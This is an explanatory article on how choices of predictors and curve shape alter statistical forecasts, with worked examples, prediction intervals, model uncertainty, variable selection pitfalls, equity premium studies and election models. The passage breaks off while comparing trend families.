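# How the choice of variables and functional form changes a statistical forecast

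## How a statistical forecast is built and where the choices enter

A statistical forecast is an estimate of a value that nobody has yet observed, calculated from data with a fitted model. The calculation is much the same in demography, economics, climate research and the tracking of AI capabilities. The forecaster picks a quantity to forecast, decides which other quantities carry information about it, assumes a mathematical relation between them, estimates the numbers in that relation from past observations, and evaluates the relation at a future date. The forecaster largely decides which variables to include and what form of relation to assume, and two people who choose differently can start from the same data and produce forecasts that differ several-fold.

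### From outcome to projection

The *outcome* is the quantity to forecast, and choosing it is part of defining the problem. *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from the OTexts online textbook by forecasting researchers Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, lists problem definition as the first of five steps. It is often the most difficult, according to the textbook, because it requires knowing how people will use the forecast. For instance, total output and output per head are different outcomes, and a model that suits one may not suit the other.

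A *predictor* is a variable used to forecast the outcome; many texts call it an independent variable or a regressor. Time can be the only predictor, and then the forecast is a trend carried forward. With any other predictor, the forecaster also needs its future values. For example, forecasting spending ten years ahead from income requires a figure for income ten years ahead. Chatfield (1998) makes this point in *Prediction Intervals*, and it partly explains why forecasts with several variables need not be more accurate than forecasts from the outcome's own past, contrary to many people's intuition.

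The *functional form* is the assumed mathematical relation between the predictors, or time, and the outcome. The commonest is linear:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

Here y is the outcome, the x's are the predictors, the β's are unknown coefficients (the model's parameters), and ε is an error term for everything the predictors leave out. Other functional forms include an exponential, in which the outcome grows by a fixed percentage per period, and an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The predictors and the functional form together make up a *specification*.

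After choosing the variables and functional form, forecasters usually estimate the coefficients from the data by least squares, which finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. *Least squares estimation*, from the same textbook, notes that this is often called "fitting" the model. Least squares compares only coefficient values within the chosen specification, so with a linear form it returns the best-fitting line even when the data follow a curve. The forecaster then puts a future date, or future values of the predictors, into the fitted equation to get the forecast.

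### Five observations, several futures

Suppose the outcome is 100, 110, 121, 133 and 146 at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the forecaster fits a straight line by least squares. The mean time is 2 and the mean outcome is 122. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from those means (115) divided by the sum of the squared time deviations (10), or 11.5. The line passes through the means, so its value at time 0 is 122 − 2 × 11.5 = 99, and its value at time t is 99 + 11.5t.

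The differences between the observed and fitted values, the *residuals*, are 1, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 1, and their squares add up to 3.5. *In-sample fit* is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it, and its usual measure is R-squared, which Gundersen (2021), in *Coefficient of Determination*, derives from the fraction of variance that the model leaves unexplained. The squared deviations of the five observations from their own mean add up to 1,326, so

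R² = 1 − 3.5 / 1,326 = 0.997.

A value of 1 would be a perfect fit. By this measure there is almost nothing left to explain.

Suppose a colleague sees growth of 10% per period in the same numbers. The curve 100 × 1.1ᵗ matches the first three observations exactly and misses the last two by 0.1 and 0.4, for an R-squared of 0.9999. A third person notices that the successive increases are 10, 11, 12 and 13, each one larger than the last. The quadratic 100 + 9.5t + 0.5t² fits the series exactly, with an R-squared of 1.

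| Time | Observed | Line | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110.5 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 122 | 121 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 133.5 | 133.1 | 133 |
| 4 | 146 | 145 | 146.4 | 146 |
| 5 | – | 156.5 | 161.1 | 160 |
| 10 | – | 214 | 259 | 245 |
| 30 | – | 444 | 1,745 | 835 |

Over the observed period the line and the exponential are never more than 1.4 apart. At time 10 they give 214 and 259, and at time 30 the exponential is almost four times the line. The gap widens because the line adds 11.5 every period, while the exponential adds a tenth of its current level, which is about 15 in the first period after the data end and about 159 in the thirtieth period.

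The line's residuals run positive, negative, positive, and OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* advises plotting residuals against each predictor because a pattern there may mean that the relation is nonlinear. But these residuals are one unit or less, so measurement noise of two or three units would hide the pattern. The pattern also doesn't show which curve to use instead. A forecaster who took the best in-sample fit would choose the quadratic and forecast less than half of what the exponential gives at time 30. A polynomial with five coefficients can pass through any five observations, so a perfect fit to five points is very weak evidence for any model.

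The statisticians Copas and Eguchi describe a tacit assumption in ordinary practice that inferences from a model will be sound if it fits the data acceptably. They also say that people prefer simple models, partly because these tend to give narrower intervals, which make the uncertainty look smaller. In the example, all three models fit acceptably, but at most one of their forecasts for time 30 can be near the truth.

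### Errors on data the model has not seen

*Out-of-sample error* is a model's error on data not used to estimate it. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that the size of the residuals does not reliably indicate the size of true forecast errors. It recommends estimating a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest.

The five observations show why. A line fitted to only the first three is 99.8 + 10.5t, with an average squared residual of about 0.06. It forecasts 131.3 and 141.8 for the other two observations, whose true values are 133 and 146. The average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, the *mean squared forecast error*, is 10.1, some 180 times the in-sample figure. The exponential and the quadratic, each estimated from the same three points, both forecast the last two observations almost perfectly, but their forecasts for time 30 still differ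 by a factor of two.

That last difficulty comes from *extrapolation*, forecasting at dates or predictor values beyond the range of the data. OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* gives an example in which the data stop at age 10 and advises against using the fitted line past that age, since nobody has checked that the linear pattern continues. Forecasting from a time trend always requires extrapolation, because future dates lie outside the sample. The test above checked forecasts one and two periods ahead, so it provides reasonable evidence about time 5 but rather little about time 30.

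### Where the error comes from, and what an interval leaves out

Even a good forecast has some error, from sources that behave differently. Random noise is the scatter of individual observations around the underlying relation, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew that relation exactly. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about a model's estimated numbers, given that the model is right. For example, five new observations from the same process would produce a slope somewhat different from 11.5. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about which specification is right. Actuaries make the same distinction for quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin or a pension fund's future surplus, as in *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance*.

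Forecasters usually express their doubt as a *prediction interval*, a lower and an upper limit between which they expect the future value to lie with a stated probability, often 95%. Chatfield gives the standard recipe as the point forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error, with the multiple taken from the normal distribution (1.96 for 95%). For a fitted straight line, the standard deviation at a future time t is

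s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where n is the number of observations, t̄ is their mean time, and s is the typical size of the noise as estimated from the residuals. The 1 under the root stands for random noise. The other two terms stand for parameter uncertainty, and the last of them grows with distance from the data, because a small error in the slope matters more the further one travels along the line. Nothing under the root stands for the possibility that the relation is not a line.

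In the example s is 1.08, and with so few observations the proper multiple is 3.18 rather than 1.96. The 95% intervals for the line are then roughly 205 to 223 at time 10 and 413 to 475 at time 30. An exponential estimated by least squares on the logarithms of the data grows by 9.93% a period, and its intervals are 256 to 260 at time 10 and 1,675 to 1,752 at time 30. The two 95% intervals at time 30 are more than a thousand units apart. The quadratic does worse still, because its residuals are all zero, so its estimated noise is zero and the formula gives an interval of zero width at 835 for time 30.

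The two sources of uncertainty differ greatly in size here. Changing the growth rate from 10% to the estimated 9.93% lowers the forecast for time 30 from 1,745 to 1,713, or 2%. Replacing the exponential with the line lowers it by three quarters. By the law of total variance, total forecast variance equals the average variance within the candidate models plus the variance between their forecasts. If the line and the exponential were equally likely to be right, the standard deviation at time 30 would be about 11 within models and about 650 between them. An ordinary prediction interval includes only the variance within the chosen model.

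In *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, Chatfield (1995) observed that statisticians traditionally estimate parameters as though the model's form were known in advance. This presupposes a "true" model, which many would regard as a fiction. He judged model uncertainty likely to be more serious than the sources of error that had received far more attention. In his view, this applies whether the model comes from subject-matter knowledge or the analyst formulates, fits and checks it on one data set, trying versions until one looks right. Such searching makes prediction intervals too narrow and biases parameter estimates. Chatfield offered partial remedies, including resampling, collecting more data and weighting several models together, but no general theoretical solution.

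In his later chapter he called it illogical to search a wide class of models for the best fit, which admits that the true model is unknown, and then forecast as if it were known. He noted that many published formulae also omit parameter uncertainty. That omission matters less, because the effect of parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is a concern mainly with fewer than about 50 observations. The effect of model uncertainty does not tend to shrink as data accumulate, at least for forecasts far outside the sample.

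In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), Hyndman recalled a 2002 study that compared prediction intervals with later observations held back from the fitting. For exponential smoothing models, which forecast from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight, intervals labelled 95% contained the actual value perhaps only 71% to 87% of the time. Hyndman attributed the gap to intervals not accounting for every source of uncertainty, which he listed as noise, parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that generated the past data will continue. A lasting change in that process, called a *structural break*, can ruin a forecast even from a model that was correct for the period it was fitted to.

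Forecasters cannot consider every possible model and rely on the data to choose among them, as Draper (1995) explains in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*. He splits a model into its structure (the functional form, the distribution of the errors and so on) and its parameters, which have meaning only within a given structure. Ideally, a forecast would average over all structures, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. But describing every possible probability model for just ten yes-or-no observations takes 1,023 numbers, while the standard assumption of independent draws with a constant chance of "yes" cuts this to one. Each further observation roughly doubles the larger figure, which therefore grows far faster than the evidence about the models. So somebody always has to rule out most structures before the data can be useful for assessing the rest. Draper sees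 the realistic choice as between a single structure treated as certain and a modest set of plausible alternatives.

### Forecasting and causation

A predictor can be useful in a forecasting model without having a causal effect on the outcome, so a fitted equation does not necessarily explain what drives that outcome. The textbook's section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* describes a beach resort where monthly ice-cream sales give reasonable forecasts of the number of drownings. Ice cream does not cause drownings, but people buy more of it and swim more on hot days, so its sales help predict the number of swimmers.

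A forecast gives the outcome to expect when a predictor is observed at a certain value, while a causal estimate gives what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the predictor and left everything else alone. The coefficient on ice-cream sales may be large, precisely estimated and useful to the resort's lifeguards when they plan their shifts, but a council can't use it to judge whether closing the kiosks would save lives.

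A predictor that doesn't cause the outcome keeps working only as long as whatever links the two stays in place. Ice cream sales, for example, can predict drownings at a seaside resort because both rise when more people visit. If the resort doubles the price of ice cream, sales fall while the sea stays as crowded as before, and a model estimated on the old prices will forecast too few drownings.

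## Choosing the predictors

In the resort example, ice-cream sales stopped predicting drownings after a price rise changed the relationship between sales and the number of visitors. Any fitted coefficient can fail in the same way, because it also reflects the influence of whatever the forecaster left out. Adding predictors doesn't easily solve this, because each one adds a coefficient to estimate and often another quantity to forecast. A forecaster who tries enough candidates will also find some that fit the past by luck.

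### Leaving a predictor out

Suppose that two predictors determine the outcome, with no noise and no constant term to keep the arithmetic short:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The forecaster uses only x₁. In the past, x₂ has always moved in proportion to x₁, so that x₂ = d·x₁. Substituting this into the equation gives

y = b₁x₁ + b₂·d·x₁ = (b₁ + b₂d)·x₁

Least squares with x₁ alone therefore returns the coefficient b₁ + b₂d instead of b₁. Econometricians call the extra term, b₂d, *omitted-variable bias*. It biases a causal estimate, because changing x₁ while holding x₂ fixed changes the outcome by b₁ per unit. It does not harm a forecast as long as d stays the same, because x₁ then carries all the information about x₂ that the forecast needs.

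Suppose the outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ = 0.5x₁. A model fitted on x₁ alone has a coefficient of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, so at x₁ = 10 it correctly forecasts 35. If the relation between the predictors changes to x₂ = −0.5x₁, the outcome at x₁ = 10 falls to 20 − 15 = 5. The model still forecasts 35, seven times the actual outcome, even though neither predictor's effect on the outcome has changed.

The forecaster can't detect this from the past data, because the short model fits them perfectly. Nor could the forecaster have estimated the long model from them. If x₂ is always exactly half of x₁, coefficients of 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as 3.5 and 0, or 0.5 and 6. The forecaster can estimate the two effects separately only if the data include periods when the predictors did not move together. In practice, x₂ is usually only loosely related to x₁. The formula still holds, with d as the slope from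 a regression of x₂ on x₁, and the part of x₂ that this regression doesn't explain goes into the error term.

After the change, including x₂ improves the forecast only if the forecaster finds out that x₂ is now −5. A forecaster who has the correct coefficients but assumes that x₂ will be 5, as it always was when x₁ was 10, also gets 35.

### When one more coefficient pays for itself

Including every available predictor avoids the danger of leaving out a relevant one, but the forecaster has to estimate each coefficient from limited data, and the estimation error ends up in the forecast.

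Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, worked out the trade-off for a model with a constant and two predictors, estimated from T observations. They assumed at first that the process generating the data stays the same and that the forecaster knows the predictors' next values. The mean squared forecast errors for one period ahead are

with both predictors: σ² × (1 + 3/T)

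without x₂: σ² × (1 + ψ²/T) × (1 + 2/T)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and ψ is the *noncentrality* of x₂, which is its true coefficient divided by the standard error of the estimated coefficient. ψ is roughly the average t-ratio of x₂ over repeated samples. Each estimated coefficient adds about σ²/T to the expected squared forecast error. Dropping x₂ removes one such term but adds about ψ²σ²/T, so the two models forecast equally well when ψ is almost exactly 1 (0.98 with 50 observations).

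Dropping the predictor x₂ in effect sets its coefficient to zero, which is wrong by the size of the true coefficient. If the forecaster keeps x₂, the coefficient has to be estimated, and the estimate is typically wrong by about one standard error. Keeping x₂ is therefore better when the size of its true coefficient is larger than that standard error.

Correlation between predictors raises the standard errors of their coefficients, so an added predictor needs a larger coefficient to improve the forecast. With 50 observations, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and two predictors that also have standard deviations of 1, x₂ needs a coefficient above about 0.16 if its correlation with x₁ is 0.5, and above about 0.45 if the correlation is 0.95. A near-duplicate of a predictor already in the model therefore needs a fairly large coefficient to be worth adding, at least while the two keep moving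 together.

Forecasters don't know a predictor's true noncentrality, so they look at its estimated t-ratio. The average squared t-ratio is about 1 + ψ², so a noncentrality of 1 corresponds to a squared t-ratio of 2, or a t-ratio of about 1.4. Using that as the cutoff amounts to a significance test at the 16% level. The conventional 5% test requires a t-ratio of about 2 and often drops predictors that would have improved the forecast. The 2021 journal version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports that a predictor with a noncentrality of 2 survives a 5% test 51% of the time and a 16% test 72% of the time. At a noncentrality of 3, the rates are 85% and 94%.

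While conditions stay stable, though, the choice of test matters little. With 50 observations, keeping x₂ only when it is significant at the 5% level, instead of always keeping it, lowers the mean squared forecast error by 1.8% if x₂ is useless and raises it by about 3% if the noncentrality of x₂ is 2.

Whether to include x₂ matters much more when there is a structural break. Castle and colleagues let the mean of x₂ jump by four standard deviations while its effect on the outcome stayed the same. The table shows the mean squared forecast error without x₂ divided by the error with it, for 50 observations, so values above 1 favour keeping x₂.

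| Situation | ψ = 0 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 | ψ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| Jump in the forecast period; forecaster knows the new value | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 5.58 |
| Jump in the forecast period; forecaster uses the predictors' past averages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jump in the last observed period; forecaster carries the latest values forward | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 2.08 |

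The break-even point stays at about 1 when x₂ jumps, because the jump multiplies the error from a missing coefficient and the error from a badly estimated one by the same factor. But a wrong choice of predictors now adds more error. Leaving out a strong predictor that jumps can make the error five or six times larger. Keeping a useless one that jumps also increases the error, because its small chance coefficient now multiplies a large number. Selecting with the 16% test limits both mistakes. When the forecaster knows the new value, the ratio for a predictor with a noncentrality of 4 falls from 5.58 to 1.02, and for a useless predictor it rises only from 0.71 to 0.76.

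These results are for a single doubtful predictor, and a loose test becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. In a larger simulation with 15 candidates, seven of them irrelevant, the true model had a mean squared error of 1.13 when the forecaster knew the future predictors. Selection at the 5% level gave 1.38, and selection at the 16% level gave 1.40. When only the irrelevant predictors jumped, the true model's error stayed at 1.13, but the errors of the selected models rose to 1.55 at the 5% level and 1.70 at the 16% level, because the looser test had kept more of the irrelevant predictors. With 15 candidates the simulations supported a level of about 10%, and Castle and colleagues generally recommend 10% to 16%.

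### Predictors that need forecasts of their own

The third row of the table shows a forecaster who does not expect the jump. Including x₂ in the model makes no difference in that case, because the effect of the unexpected jump far outweighs everything else. Most forecasts that use predictors have this problem to some degree, because the predictors' future values must also be forecast.

A predictor that must itself be forecast is worth including only if its forecast is more accurate, on average, than a guess that it will be at its mean. Let y = b·x + e, where x is a deviation from its average. Leaving x out amounts to assuming that x will be average, and gives an expected squared error of b² times the variance of x, plus the variance of e. Using a forecast of x replaces the variance of x with the mean squared error of that forecast. If that error is larger than the variance of x, dropping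 x improves the forecast of y. The economist Richard Ashley proved a theorem to this effect in 1983, and Allen applied it to cranberries a year later in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models*.

Ocean Spray, the growers' cooperative, wanted yield forecasts to decide how many storage bins to lease. Allen's model of Massachusetts yields from 1932 to 1979 used time, indicators for sprinkler irrigation and wet harvesting, and temperatures in December, February and July. It had an R-squared of 0.91, but someone making a forecast in December does not know February's temperature.

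| Weather in the model | Actual temperature | Forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.32 | 57.32 |
| December | 57.27 | 57.32 |
| February | 49.87 | 60.52 |
| December and February | 48.94 | 62.07 |

February temperature clearly affects cranberry yields, and knowing it cuts the error by 13%. Using a forecast of it instead makes the error 6% larger than ignoring the weather. So the best model for explaining yields was a poor one for forecasting them in December. The recommendation was to start with the model without weather and add the temperatures as they become available. These errors come from the same years used to estimate the models, but forecasts for 1980 to 1983 showed the same pattern.

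The theorem's test would not have detected the February problem. July temperature fails the test because its mean squared forecast error, 3.20, exceeds its variance, 2.98. February passes, with an error of 15.71 against a variance of 17.19, but passing does not guarantee that a predictor helps. Ashley's own tests left doubt about whether a predictor helped whenever the ratio of error to variance was above about 0.7, and February's is 0.91.

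Weather is an extreme case, as Allen acknowledged. Population a few years ahead is much easier to forecast, and time needs no forecasting. Economic predictors lie somewhere in between. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* compared models of UK inflation with and without unemployment. The model without unemployment had a forecast error of 0.530. The error of the model with unemployment was 0.535 when the forecaster knew the unemployment rate, 0.519 when the forecaster used its past average and 0.549 when the forecaster carried the latest figure forward. The differences are small, so the choice hardly mattered.

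The method used to forecast the predictors can matter more than the choice of predictors. In the 15-candidate simulation, Castle and colleagues made the relevant predictors jump by four standard deviations and had each method forecast the following period. Even with the true list of predictors, assuming that they would return to their past averages gave a mean squared error of 39.5, while a method based on their latest values gave 2.5. Selecting the predictors with tests at the 5% or 16% level, instead of using the true list, raised these errors by less than two points. Without the jump, using past averages would have been better, with an error of 1.6 against 2.0.

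When the forecaster also had to forecast the predictors, the true list of predictors gave the lowest error in only 4 of 14 simulated settings. A model that forecast the outcome from its own previous value alone ranked second out of eight methods.

One way around the problem is to use only values that are already available, for example by relating next month's outcome to this month's predictors. This works for short horizons, but few predictors are of much use for forecasting an outcome ten years ahead.

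### Searching through many candidates

So far the forecaster has had a short list of predictors and has decided on each one. Often there are dozens of candidates and no theory to rank them, so the forecaster uses a procedure to choose.

Some procedures score every specification and pick the best. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

where L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the observed data, and K is the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second charges 2 for every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges log n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. For a single extra predictor, AIC amounts to the 16% test described above. With 100 observations BIC charges 4.6, which requires a t-ratio of about 2.1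 and amounts to a 3% test, and the test tightens as the data grow. AIC therefore suits someone who wants a good forecast and can tolerate a few useless predictors, and BIC suits someone who cares more about keeping them out.

AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when a model has many parameters relative to the data. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) used a corrected version that adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to the penalty, where K is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. With 40 observations, the eleventh parameter then raises the penalty by about 3.8 instead of 2.

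Scoring every specification quickly becomes laborious, since 20 candidate predictors allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Stepwise selection tests only some of them. It usually starts with no predictors and adds the one with the strongest test result, then the next strongest given the first, and so on, removing any that no longer pass the test. It stops when no other candidate qualifies. Because each choice depends on the predictors already included, the procedure can miss the best combination.

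The lasso works differently. It estimates all the coefficients at once by minimizing

Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for observation i. The second term penalizes large coefficients, so the procedure pulls all of them towards zero and sets the weak ones to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer predictors in the model, and forecasters usually set λ by checking which value forecasts held-out data best. For prediction with many candidates, freerangestats.info (2024) recommends the lasso over stepwise selection.

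Forecasters often judge a model on the same data that all of these procedures use to choose its predictors. A predictor's t-ratio reflects both its relation to the outcome and chance, so choosing the highest t-ratios favors predictors that look strong by chance. If fifty independent predictors have no relation to the outcome, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. On average, AIC will keep about eight of them and a 5% test two or three.

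In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that selecting predictors by their significance can make noise look predictive. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors. Regressing the outcome on all 50 gave an R-squared of 0.50, about what chance alone would produce, since the expected R-squared for 50 noise predictors and 100 observations is 50/99. The regression as a whole was not significant, with a p-value of 0.53. Freedman then did what many analysts do and reran the regression with only the 15 predictors that were significant at the 25% level. This time R-squared was 0.36 and the overall p-value was 0.0005. Fourteen of the 15 predictors were significant at the 25% level, and six were significant at the 5% level, up from one in the first regression.

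The second regression is misleading because its tests assume Freedman chose the 15 predictors in advance and don't adjust for the 35 he discarded. A forecaster who saw only this regression would have good reason to trust it.

On new observations from the same random process, however, the model with all 50 predictors has an expected mean squared forecast error about twice that of forecasting the average. Screening reduces the error, but the screened model still forecasts worse than the average does, because the true coefficient of every predictor is zero.

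Lukacs and colleagues repeatedly simulated data with 40 observations and 20 noise predictors, then applied stepwise selection at the 15% level, the default in the statistical package SAS. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. With a 5% entry level, the intervals would never contain zero, because a predictor then gets in only when its interval excludes zero.

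They also tested a weak but real predictor, with a true coefficient of 0.05. When stepwise selection picked it, the estimate averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. This may be the more worrying result for forecasting, because even a search that finds a real predictor tends to overestimate its effect, and the forecast then reacts too strongly whenever that predictor changes. Lukacs and colleagues stress that most methods that choose a single best model from a small sample will behave similarly. The lasso offsets some of the exaggeration by shrinking its estimates.

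Variable selection can still pick noise when some of the candidates are real predictors. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, found that a large share of the selected predictors was noise in most samples, particularly when there were many candidates relative to observations. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, whose first author is a different Freedman, concluded that stepwise tests become misleading in practice at about one candidate for every four observations. Economic and political forecasts can easily exceed that ratio, especially counting candidates that the analyst tried but never reported.

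### The equity premium

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. Economists have proposed many predictors for it, including dividend yields, interest rates, inflation, and the ratio of companies' book value to their market value. The premium is a good test case because one simple forecast, its average up to the forecast date, is hard to beat. Someone who thinks nothing predicts the premium would use that average.

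In-sample results cannot show which predictors will forecast well. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that every standard predictor beat the historical average in-sample. But a least-squares regression with a constant term never fits worse than the average of the same data, because setting its other coefficient to zero gives that average. This result was therefore nearly certain in advance and is very weak evidence about forecasting.

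In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, first a working paper and then a 2008 article, Goyal and Welch tested how investors would have done using each predictor with only the data available at each date. According to the working paper, none of the predictors would have helped an investor beat the historical average. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, summarizes the 2008 findings a little more mildly, saying that most models that had once performed well, especially around the oil shocks of the early 1970s, forecast poorly afterwards.

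In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer predictors from 26 papers, together with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of those still significant performed poorly out of sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests.

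An earlier version of the results, in Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists each predictor with data to 2020. Its out-of-sample R-squared is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared forecast error to that of the historical average, so a positive figure means that the predictor beat the average. Of the 54 rows in the list, some of which repeat a predictor, 16 have a positive R-squared. These include seven of the 15 rows with a significant in-sample coefficient and nine of the other 39. Predictors with significant in-sample results therefore beat the average more often, but more than half of those results still did not.

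| Predictor | Data | In-sample t-ratio | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R², % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | Monthly | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Earnings-price ratio | Monthly | 1.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.24 |
| Treasury bill rate | Monthly | −1.71 | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income | Quarterly | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57 |
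| Investment relative to capital | Quarterly | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26 |
| Company accruals | Annual | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68 |

The coefficient on consumption relative to wealth and income was large and positive in the first half of the sample and negative in the second, and forecasts that relied on it did far worse than the average. An omitted variable could explain the change of sign if its relation to the predictor had changed, but we can't tell from the figures whether that happened here. Accruals, which measure how far companies' reported earnings depart from their cash flow, appear to predict very well, but a yearly series has few observations, and after dozens of tests the best result is probably partly luck.

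Even these counts leave out the choices researchers make before formal selection begins. *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) starts from 46 published predictors, keeps the 24 that have monthly figures and few gaps, and takes logarithms of three of them after exploring the data. Each step is reasonable, but another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

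Some economists have defended predictability. In 2008 John Campbell and Samuel Thompson found that many predictors beat the historical average if the forecaster applies mild restrictions, such as ignoring a coefficient whose sign contradicts theory. They granted that the gains were small but argued that an investor would still find them worth having.

Another defence is that the predictors work, but only some of the time. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025) suggests that the failures might come from models that ignore instability in the coefficients. Rossi offers some support, citing work in which oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices during the 1970s and then stopped being one. This defends the economic reasoning behind the predictors better than it defends the forecasts, because an investor gains from a predictor that works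 only in some decades by knowing, at the time, whether it is working.

A more recent defence is that earlier models were too simple. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou (2024) passed the Goyal and Welch predictors through random sine and cosine functions to create far more predictors than there were observations. They estimated the coefficients by ridge regression, which resembles the lasso but penalizes squared coefficients, so it shrinks them without setting any to zero. They reported that the forecasts were useful for deciding when to hold stocks, and that performance kept improving as they added predictors, which they called the "virtue of complexity".

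Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, with up to 12,000 derived predictors and training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. Without a penalty, the out-of-sample error rose sharply when the number of predictors was close to the number of observations, then fell as more were added, but never below the error of the historical average. With a very heavy penalty, the error was lower and the forecasts almost exactly matched the historical average.

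They explain the match by counting how many numbers the model can effectively adjust. A model with 15 predictors, a constant and no penalty has 16. A model with a thousand predictors and a huge penalty has about one, the constant, which equals the average return in the training window. On this view, the complex model succeeded to the extent that it indirectly computed the average. Kelly and his co-authors had left out the constant, but they had not centred their derived predictors on zero, so the model could still capture the average through those predictors. When Guo and colleagues centred them, the forecasting power disappeared.

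They also proved that if the predictors contain no information, the best ridge penalty is infinite and the best forecast is the historical average. The proof assumes independent errors and a lot of data, and stock returns provide neither. A resampling test is probably more persuasive evidence. In that test, models trained on the real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on scrambled versions with no predictive content.

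### Presidential elections

Political scientists often forecast US presidential elections from "fundamentals", such as economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the president's party has held office. They have far less data than stock market forecasters, since only 16 elections took place from 1952 to 2012, but they have many possible predictors. Growth can mean growth in output, income or jobs, over the last quarter, the last year or the whole term, and approval ratings exist for many dates.

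A forecaster with ten candidate predictors can build 175 models that use one, two or three of them. With 16 observations, a model with three noise predictors has an expected R-squared of 0.20, and the best of the 120 three-predictor models will have a much higher one. On new elections, three useless predictors would raise the expected mean squared forecast error by about 27% compared with forecasting the average. Sixteen results are too few to identify the right model among 175, and a forecaster who publishes only one hides how much the models' forecasts differ. One way to show how much the choice of predictors matters is extreme bounds analysis, which reports how far a coefficient moves as the other predictors change.

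Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing*, argued that most forecasts of this kind are more precise than the historical record can support. They said forecasters generally overlooked the uncertainty from estimating coefficients, choosing a specification, and translating vote shares into an Electoral College result. They built a model that allows for all three and applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. For predictors of typical strength, they concluded that a 95% prediction interval should extend about 7 points either side of the forecast for the national vote share, and about 10 points for a single state.

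A candidate with a forecast of 52% could therefore end up anywhere from 45% to 59%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that candidate has about a 71% chance of winning the popular vote. A forecaster who claimed an interval of only 3 points either side of 52% would put the chance at 90%.

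## Choosing the curve for a trend over time

Political scientists with 16 elections and many candidate predictors mainly struggle to choose among them. A forecaster who uses time as the only predictor avoids that problem and only has to choose a functional form. Several forms can fit the past about equally well, as they did for the five observations from 100 to 146.

### How growth depends on the level

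The main families of curve differ in how fast the outcome grows at a given level. Let y be the outcome at time t and dy/dt its growth per period. Every curve in the table starts at 100 and at first grows by 10 per period.

| Family | Growth, dy/dt | Curve | Level at time 5 | At time 10 | At time 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a | y₀ + at | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| Quadratic | b + 2ct | y₀ + bt + ct² | 156 | 225 | 625 |
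| Logistic | ry(1 − y/K) | K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 162 | 252 | 757 |
| Exponential | ry | y₀e^(rt) | 165 | 272 | 2,009 |
| Hyperbolic | y²/C | C / (t* − t) | 200 | infinite | – |

Here y₀ is the starting level, and the forecaster estimates the other constants. The quadratic in the table has c = 0.25, and the logistic has K = 1,000.

A linear trend's percentage growth falls as the outcome rises. A quadratic trend's percentage growth also falls, although the amount it adds each period rises steadily. With the numbers in the table, that amount always equals the square root of the level. An exponential trend grows at a constant percentage rate r, so it doubles every ln(2)/r periods, or about every seven periods here.

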